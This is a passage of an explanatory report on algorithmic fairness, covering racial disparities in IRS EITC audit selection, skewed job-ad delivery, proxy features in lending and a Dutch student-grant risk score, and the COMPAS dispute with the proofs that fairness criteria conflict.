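That credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and moderate-income workers, especially those with children. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no income tax. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses.

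The IRS does not collect data on race, and it selects returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) for audit largely by automatic processes. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers (1.45% compared with 0.31%), but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, although other ways of dividing the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. By the lower estimate of the disparity, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Among unmarried men claiming dependents, the difference between Black and other claimants exceeded four percentage points.

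Black claimants underpaid more on average, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. To look for another cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate two objectives, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. One was to find the most underpaid tax of any kind, and the other was to find the largest overclaims of refundable credits. For each objective, they compared an oracle with a random forest that predicted the amounts.

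| How the auditor chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 tax year | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underpaid tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the objective reverses the racial pattern because each objective selects returns with different errors. A credit has a maximum value, so overclaims are limited in size, and they often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The oracle that targeted overclaimed credits picked returns with such an error 80% of the time. Hidden income has no such limit, and some people with substantial business earnings report so little of them that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC. The oracle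 that targeted total underpaid tax picked returns with understated business income 86% of the time.

Black claimants more often made errors about dependents (27% of returns compared with 16%). One likely reason is that the law generally prevents people from claiming the child of a partner they live with but have not married, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Very large amounts of hidden business income, by contrast, were more common among other claimants.

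The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the link between the simulations and its actual audits is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. According to government documents, the main program for selecting EITC returns targets people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated credit model produces nearly the same racial gap as the real audits, and actual audits track predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underpayment.

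### What the prediction model adds

The objective explains only part of the gap. An oracle that looked for overclaimed credits would audit Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than other claimants. The random forest with the same objective has a gap of 1.75 points, and the IRS's actual gap was 1.96 points.

A little algebra shows why the difference between the oracle and the model matters. Let c be the share of a group that the oracle would audit. Let m be the share of those people whom the model misses, and w the share of everyone else whom it wrongly selects. The model then audits this share of the group:

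c(1 − m) + (1 − c)w.

If m and w are the same for Black claimants (B) and other claimants (N), the gap between their audit rates is

(c_B − c_N)(1 − m − w).

Equal error rates in both groups would therefore shrink the oracle's gap. If the model missed 70% of the people it should have selected and wrongly selected 1% of the rest in each group, the gap would fall from 1.08 points to 0.31. It rose to 1.75, so the error rates must differ by race. Elzayn and colleagues did find that the model wrongly selected Black claimants more often and missed fewer of the Black claimants it should have selected.

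The IRS's own score for judging whether a child qualifies showed the same pattern of errors. Missing records are a plausible cause. The IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, and the father's details were missing for 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9% for other taxpayers. When the researchers removed six inputs associated with race from their simulated model, the gap narrowed substantially while performance stayed about the same. So even an agency that insists on pursuing credits could avoid part of the gap, although these six inputs may not be the right ones to remove from the IRS's model.

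The choice between predicting probabilities and predicting amounts mattered less here than in the study of income. Ranking by probability raised the relative audit rate of Black claimants when the aim was to find total underpaid tax, but lowered it when the aim was to find overclaimed credits. Builders can't assume that a change that helps poorer taxpayers under one objective will narrow a racial gap under another.

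### Is it reasonable to pursue credits?

The improper payment rate on refundable tax credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, a total of about $28.1 billion, according to Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026). The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes how Congress and government watchdogs responded to similar figures by pressing the IRS to audit more EITC claimants.

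But a dollar of hidden income costs the Treasury as much as a dollar of overclaimed credit, and Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits. In the simulations, audits selected by predicted total underpaid tax found an average of $10,164 each, compared with $5,952 for audits selected by predicted overclaimed credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns, and the share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%. The average audit would therefore cost roughly $310 more and find about $4,200 more tax.

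Elzayn and colleagues recommend shifting the objective at least partly toward total underpaid tax. The practical obstacle is a shortage of examiners who can handle business accounts, so they expect that the IRS would at first have to audit fewer EITC returns. Under a complete switch, the predictive model would select other claimants for audit at almost four times the rate of Black claimants.

The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers for some of the disparity. The figures it gave the advisory committee only weakly support this. Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those using high-risk preparers, a gap too small to produce a threefold difference in audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues also found that the disparity remained after they adjusted for how people prepared their returns.

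### What the IRS changed

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed how the IRS measures success. *Tax Enforcement* (GAO, 2024) found that the IRS judged its EITC selection system mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that lead to no additional revenue. A low rate is supposed to mean that the system finds people who broke the rules. But the IRS also counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer doesn't reply.

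Suppose the IRS sends 100 audit letters. Fifty people don't answer, 25 are found to have overclaimed, and 25 prove that their claims were correct. The IRS would report a no-change rate of 25%, although half of those who answered had made correct claims. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep selecting people who don't answer letters. GAO recommended calculating the rate without cases where people didn't reply and also considering the revenue at stake. The IRS agreed, but the recommendations were still open in January 2025.

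*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the changes that followed. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records, although fathers' details remained incomplete more often for Black and Hispanic claimants. It also planned two trials of machine learning. One would use a new model to look for ineligible credit claims, keeping the old objective but trying to predict it better. The other began in August 2024 and looks for incorrect business expenses on returns that claim credits, which tests part of the change in objective that Elzayn and colleagues proposed.

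TIGTA had no results from either trial to report, and it criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS says it wants people with similar levels of noncompliance to face similar chances of an audit. That leaves open whether "noncompliance" means overclaimed credits or all underpaid tax, a choice that reversed the racial pattern in the simulations.

The clearest change was that the division that handles most EITC cases started 53% fewer EITC audits, down from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. This spares many Black taxpayers an audit, but it does not by itself make selection more even. If the IRS halved its audits without changing how it chose people, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

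Staff cuts have since made further changes harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that between January and May 2025, the IRS research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The same unit estimates taxpayers' race for studies of audit disparities. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing audits because it might lack the staff to carry them out. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September 2026 that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people with the highest and lowest incomes. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported the same month that the agency had not assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

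### Who sees a job advertisement

The IRS chooses its own objective, but an employer who advertises on a social network leaves part of that choice to the platform. The employer sets a budget and describes an audience, and the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time a user opens a page, advertisers compete in an automatic auction. The platform typically weighs each bid along with the predicted chance that the user will click, and tries to get the advertiser the most clicks for the money.

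The choice of what to reward can exclude a group without anyone intending it. Suppose it costs 1 cent to show an ad to a man and 1.5 cents to show it to a woman, because shops bid more for women's attention. Men click on a certain job ad 1% of the time and women 1.2%. A click from a man then costs $1.00 and a click from a woman $1.25. A system that minimizes the cost per click spends the whole budget on men, although women are more interested in the job.

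Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a milder version of this in a field test across 191 countries. They ran an ad for science and technology careers aimed at both men and women. The platform showed it to about 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the difference to price, since advertisers compete to reach younger women, which makes showing them ads cost more.

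Predicted interest can skew delivery as well. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for different jobs with the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Delivery remained skewed when the researchers made the ads' pictures so transparent that software could detect them but people could not, which indicates that Facebook's system was acting on its own analysis of the pictures rather than on users' reactions to them.

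Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether gender skew in ad delivery only reflects real differences in interest or qualifications. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women. Facebook delivered the paired ads to audiences that differed in the same way. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without it.

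European equality bodies have started to treat skewed ad delivery as discrimination. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion later that year and called the practice indirect discrimination. Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, in which Facebook showed ads for jobs such as mechanic mostly to men and for jobs such as preschool teacher mostly to women. Neither body can force Meta to change its system.

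In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to adjust the delivery of housing ads so that the people who see an ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. Meta said it would extend the system to job ads. Such an adjustment means advertisers get less for their money. In the invented example, $100 spent only on men buys 10,000 views and 100 clicks. If the platform had to show the ad to equal numbers of men and women, the same money would buy 8,000 views and 88 clicks.

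## Choosing the inputs and handling stand-ins for protected attributes

Once builders have a target and an objective, they choose which facts about a person the model may use. Deleting the protected attribute, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, rarely removes the attribute's influence, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a lender records five yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they rent their home. Each fact is true of 70% of people in B and 30% of people in A, and within each group the facts are unrelated. Guessing someone's group from one fact works 70% of the time. Going by the majority of the five facts works 84% of the time, and going by the majority of fifteen such facts works 95%. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that someone belongs to B by 7/3, so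 the odds that an applicant with five belongs to B are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1.

Real inputs carry overlapping information, so each one adds less than in this example, but models often use many more than five. A model can also use this information without explicitly predicting anyone's group. If people in B have worse labels for any reason, training can attach a small penalty to each of the five facts, and together these penalties lower the scores of people who resemble members of B.

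Deleting inputs works if builders delete enough of them. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute, until the remaining inputs carried almost no information about it. On the income data, which started with strong stand-ins, biased labels did less harm as more inputs were removed. A model with so few inputs may no longer predict well enough to be useful, so builders need to know which inputs are worth removing.

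### Prediction within groups

Suppose 10% of borrowers in A and 20% in B default. Most people in B (80%) live in the east of the city, compared with 20% of people in A. People in B are also more likely to have missed a payment in the past (60% compared with 20%). Default depends only on missed payments, which gives these default rates:

| Borrowers | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
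| Live in the east | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Live in the west | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Have missed a payment | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Have never missed a payment | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Within each group, location makes no difference. It predicts default only because it indicates which group someone belongs to, so a lender who sees only the last column will conclude that people in the east are riskier. A lender who already knows about missed payments loses nothing by deleting location.

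Missed payments are harder to judge. They predict default within each group, so a lender who ignores them will turn away reliable borrowers and accept unreliable ones. But people in B are three times as likely to have missed a payment, perhaps partly because earlier lenders charged them more. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes "legitimate" characteristics as those that strongly predict the outcome but not the protected attribute. Missed payments fail the second condition, as would many other useful inputs.

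*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve uses a narrower definition of a proxy, under which an input counts only if its association with the outcome runs entirely through the protected attribute. Location would count, but missed payments would not, however strongly they indicated someone's group.

This definition is only as reliable as the labels. In the earlier example of the heavily policed neighborhood, a person's address predicts arrest even among people of the same race, so the definition would not count address as a proxy, even if address had nothing to do with offending.

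### Finding proxy features

A builder can start by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues did. If it predicts well, the builder can look for the inputs responsible by removing each in turn and seeing how much worse the second model becomes. This can miss inputs that duplicate each other, since removing either one alone changes little. The builder can then check how much each suspect input improves predictions of the outcome among people in the same group, as in the table above.

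A strong proxy for a protected attribute can have a simple correlation with it that is close to zero. Sharma simulated a numerical input for which one tenth of the values came mostly from members of a minority group that made up 20% of the population. In the strongest version, 91% of the people in that tenth belonged to the group, but the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02 because those values lay in the middle of the range.

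These checks also require data on group membership, which lenders usually have to impute. Suppose the imputation method gives every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance. A neighborhood where 95% of people are members will then appear to have only 86%. Checking postal codes against race imputed from addresses is also unreliable because the imputation already relies on where people live.

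### A test for single inputs

Sharma proposes a procedure for lenders that tests each input and adjusts the ones that fail. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the input's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bands of a number or the separate answers to a question.
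2. Find the region where the protected group makes up the largest share of people.
3. Flag the input if that share reaches the threshold T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ), where π is the group's share of the population and B is how many times higher the odds of membership must be in that region than overall.
4. Train an adjuster, a model that uses a person's other, unflagged inputs to calculate a correction to the flagged value. Training penalizes both large corrections and regions where the group remains concentrated.
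5. Compare the accuracy of the main model with the original input, with the adjusted input and with neither.

The formula makes the test equally strict for large and small groups. With B set to 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. If the threshold were 95% for both, the test would flag an input for the smaller group only if it multiplied the odds of belonging to that group by about 614.

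Sharma tested the procedure on simulated and census data, not on loans. In the simulations, every flagged input passed after adjustment. Adjusting a strongly predictive input kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

The task was to predict from Californian census data whether people earned more than $50,000. With B set to 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race". People in that category were concentrated among those without a high school diploma, making up at least 29% of that group, just above the threshold of 28%. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed easily. Deleting education lowered accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One version of the adjustment cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to accuracy.

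The choice of B therefore matters a great deal. Sharma suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. But a lender who does this can't use the test to find out whether those inputs should be acceptable.

Sharma acknowledges that the test examines inputs only one at a time. Each of the five facts in the first example multiplies the odds by just 7/3, so all five would pass even with B at 3. The adjustment has a related weakness, because its correction depends only on the other inputs. The main model also receives those inputs, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and recover the original value. This may be part of the reason the adjustment reduces accuracy so little.

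### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula, which people wrote by hand without any machine learning:

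score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment for mismatched age records).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those registered close to their parents got more points. A 21-year-old living three kilometers from their parents got 65 points. With no age adjustment, multiplying by the education factor gave a score of 78 for a student at the lowest vocational levels and 52 for a university student. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so only the vocational student fell in that group.

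The formula did not include migration background, but in 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had one. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked the government whether it was naive to claim that ethnicity played no role because the algorithm did not include it.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) answered that question with national statistics on the students' origins. In 2014 the formula rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. The main causes were the points for living close to parents and the higher factor for vocational education, both more common among students with a non-European background.

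Age had a less obvious effect. Young students got more points, and overall they were less likely to have a non-European background. But students with that background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometer of their parents, which a check of age alone would not have shown.

Staff then chose whom to investigate, which widened the gap. Students with a non-European background were selected for home visits 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and were three times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and points to working instructions such as one that exempted student residences from visits. Staff also gave extra attention to students living near their parents, even though that distance had already counted against them.

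DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). This comparison covers the whole selection process, so it does not show that each input helped. In random samples from 2014 and 2017, some distances were consistently linked to misuse, but education was linked to it in only one of the two years, and age in neither. The samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total, so a real link could easily have gone undetected, and they were too small to compare misuse between students of different origins.

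Distance therefore resembles missed payments in the lending example, but the case for using education was weak. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. DUO checked the formula in 2019, but only for direct discrimination, and found none.

In June 2023, the education minister ordered DUO to stop using the formula and later apologized for indirect discrimination, according to a Tweede Kamer debate. The government also announced €61 million in compensation. The education ministry's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, describes a case in which a court excluded the evidence against a student because it came from discriminatory selection.

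Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have spotted the problem without data on students' origin. Their tool grouped students with similar inputs and searched for groups with an unusually large share of high-risk ratings. In one group, the formula had rated 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of students in that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. The differences in risk ratings are unsurprising, because the tool grouped students by the same three inputs that determined their scores. The tool could show which students the formula targeted, but the researchers still needed national statistics to link those students to migration background.

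### Earnest and the college default rate

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, as Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Disparate Impact Lives*. One issue was Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest gave people applying to refinance student loans points based on their college's rate, and a higher total score brought a better interest rate. Two applicants with identical finances could therefore get different offers because other people from one applicant's college had defaulted more often.

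The attorney general alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denies the allegations. The settlement document does not give the size of the disparity or show how well the college rate predicted default within each racial group. It is therefore unclear whether the input was more like location or more like missed payments in the lending example.

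The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate or school rank in any current or future model. Earnest had already dropped the default rate from its refinancing model in September 2017, so the new requirement to test its models every year probably matters more. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model designed this way can reproduce the effects of an input used in the earlier decisions, even if it never receives that input itself.

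### What to do with a proxy feature

Builders who find a proxy feature have several options:

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the input | The model loses that clue to group membership | Lower accuracy if the input predicts within groups, and other inputs may still give the group away |
| Transform the input | The model keeps part of the useful information | Some loss of accuracy, and a flexible model may undo the change |
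| Keep the input | The model keeps all the useful information | The disparity remains, and the builder may have to justify it in law |
| Include the protected attribute in training only | Other inputs no longer stand in for it | Builders need sensitive data, predictions may be less accurate, and the law may be unclear |

Dropping an input is best when it adds nothing within groups, as with location in the lending example. A simple transformation can help when only some of an input's values reveal a protected attribute. Sharma gives the example of credit history length, which is useful to lenders but can also indicate age. Capping it at a certain number of years makes it harder to identify older applicants.

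In the European Union, an organization can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination. More than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women.

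The last option in the table, which is less familiar, is to use group membership in training but not when making predictions. In the lending example, a model trained on location alone predicts an 18% risk of default in the east and 12% in the west. If the lender adds group membership in training, the model learns that the groups differ by 10 percentage points and that location makes no difference. The lender can then treat every applicant as an equal mix of the two groups when making predictions. Everyone gets a predicted risk of 15%, so people no longer pay more for living in the east. But this overestimates the average risk in A and underestimates it in B. Sharma notes that it is unsettled whether the law allows lenders to use demographic data even during development.

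### The case for a group-aware model

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model should sometimes use the protected attribute when making predictions. Their example is a college that asks for letters of recommendation from teachers who are biased against one racial group. Call that group B and the other group A, and suppose the bias lowers every rating for students in B by one point out of ten. A rating of 6 for a student in B then means the same as a 7 for a student in A. A model that ignores group membership has to treat all 6s alike, so it underrates students in B. If the model can use group membership, it can learn that students in B get better college grades than their letters suggest and correct for the missing point.

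The college could ignore the letters instead. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that decision-makers often have no unbiased substitute. A mortgage lender, for example, can hardly judge risk without any information about income, assets or past repayments.

Their argument depends on college grades being fair. If professors also mark down students in B, a group-aware model will learn to predict those lower grades. Including group membership as an input can increase a disparity even when the labels are correct. In the hiring example at the start of this report, the group-aware model led the employer to hire nobody from B because the test was less accurate for that group. Builders therefore need to compare models with and without group membership on outcomes they trust.

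The legal objection to a group-aware model is that it treats people differently because of a protected attribute, which much of discrimination law is meant to prevent. Tolan describes direct discrimination in Europe as treating someone differently because they belong to a protected group. Kleinberg and colleagues say the legal position in their example is not entirely clear. European data protection law also restricts collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but how the Act relates to data protection law is still uncertain.

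There is also a moral objection that two applicants with identical files can get different scores. A student in B whose teacher wrote a fair letter would still get the extra point, while a student in A with an unfair teacher would not. People who believe that everyone has a right to be judged on their own record may find this unacceptable even if it makes predictions more accurate. But the records are already biased, so a college that gives equal letters the same weight will score equally able students differently. Kleinberg and colleagues would allow more use of protected attributes only if regulators also ensure that builders choose appropriate targets and data.

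### Following the causal path

In a causal approach, the builder draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects to show how a protected attribute affects a prediction, then decides which paths are acceptable. In the lending example, group membership could affect a score through where someone lives or through missed payments.

Suppose a model adds 6 percentage points to a person's predicted risk if they live in the east and 25 points if they have missed a payment. People in B are 60 percentage points more likely than people in A to live in the east, so location adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points to the gap in average predicted risk. They are also 40 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment, which adds 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. A builder who accepts the part of the gap that comes from missed payments but not the part that comes from location would remove 3.6 of the 13.6 points. A builder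 who thinks earlier discrimination caused the missed payments might want to remove the whole gap.

The result depends on whether the graph is right, and more than one graph often fits the data. Suppose that within each group, people in the east miss more payments. Living there might make it harder to pay on time, for example because jobs are further away. Or people who have fallen behind might move there because rents are lower. Removing the effect of location means also adjusting for some of the missed payments in the first case, but not in the second. We cannot tell from the correlation alone which graph is right, although records of when people moved might help.

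The same difficulty affects counterfactual fairness, the test of whether a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Isley and colleagues needed fewer assumptions when they changed only the names, pronouns and similar cues in university applications. Their method measures how those cues affect a prediction, but not how gender may have influenced an applicant's choice of major or career.

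## The fairness criteria and the proof that they conflict

Counterfactual fairness is one of many proposed definitions of a fair model. Most of the others don't require a causal graph and compare groups using only each person's group, the system's score or decision, and the outcome that followed. When that outcome is more common in one group than in another, a useful model can rarely satisfy all of these definitions at once.

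### Comparing groups

Let G be a person's group (a or b) and S the person's score. Let D = 1 if the system selects or flags the person, and Y = 1 if the person has the outcome. The expression P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system selects someone, given that this person belongs to group a. The main group criteria are:

- Statistical parity, which means equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
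- Equalized odds, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, the case y = 1.
- Predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).
- Calibration within groups, which means that scores are accurate probabilities in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and both groups g.

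In the earlier hiring example, the group-blind model selects 500 people from each group, so it satisfies statistical parity. But it selects 90% of the qualified applicants in A and only 60% of those in B, which violates equal opportunity. It also violates predictive parity, because 90% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 60% of those from B.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Every approved applicant in group A has a score of 90%, while in group B half have 90% and half have 60%. Every score is accurate, yet 90% of approved applicants repay in group A and 75% in group B.

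All these criteria concern averages, so a system can meet them and still treat two nearly identical people differently. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar people. If M(x) is the chance that the system selects person x, and d(x, z) measures how much x and z differ for the purpose at hand, then M(x) and M(z) may differ by at most d(x, z). Someone has to define d. An employer, for example, would have to decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree, and that choice may be as contentious as the hiring decision itself. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph instead of a similarity measure.

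### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between group criteria became widely known through COMPAS, the company Northpointe's program for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

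| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for White defendants. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48% of White defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

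Northpointe replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of White defendants (505 of 854) were arrested again, so a higher-risk score meant about the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct and came from the same table.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in error rates even when counting only scores of 8 or more, the cut-off preferred by some critics who thought ProPublica's was too low. Differences in criminal records did not fully explain the gaps. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

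ProPublica's data contained an error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, which raised the overall share with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra people with new arrests inflate the positive predictive values but barely affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people without a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

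### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that a system with predictive parity will generally have unequal error rates if base rates differ. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The system correctly flags n × p × TPR people, where TPR is its true positive rate, and wrongly flags n × (1 − p) × FPR people, where FPR is its false positive rate. If its positive predictive value is PPV, then for each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. So

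n × (1 − p) × FPR = n × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by n × (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the invented example below, PPV and TPR are both 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
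| People flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| People flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so the false positive rate is four times as high in group A.

The formula leaves some choice about which rates differ. Chouldechova describes three options, and the table applies them to ProPublica's counts, leaving the rates for White defendants unchanged. Each cell gives the rate for Black defendants, then for White defendants.

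| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 72%, 52% | 45%, 23% | 63%, 59% |
| Only true positive rates differ | 32%, 52% | 23%, 23% | 59%, 59% |
| Only false positive rates differ | 52%, 52% | 38%, 23% | 59%, 59% |
| Only predictive values differ | 52%, 52% | 23%, 23% | 70%, 59% |

These combinations are arithmetically possible, though COMPAS may not rank defendants well enough to achieve all of them. They show that the base rates made some disparity unavoidable, but not the particular one ProPublica found. For example, with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the gap in false positive rates would have been 15 percentage points instead of 21.

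A yes-or-no system can avoid the conflict if it never flags anyone wrongly. Its positive predictive value is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of people with the outcome in each group. Few systems that predict human behavior come close to this.

### The proof for risk scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They asked when a score can be calibrated within each group while the two groups' average scores are equal among people with the outcome and equal among people without it. These two requirements about averages extend equalized odds from decisions to scores.

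The proof starts with calibration, which requires that if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, 30 of them have the outcome. Those 100 scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, and its average score equals its base rate, p.

Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py, so

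(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the odds p/(1 − p) differ too, so multiplying them by 1 − y gives the same x in both groups only if 1 − y = 0. Then y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores can't go above 1 or below 0, the score must predict perfectly, with exactly 1 for everyone with the outcome and exactly 0 for everyone else.

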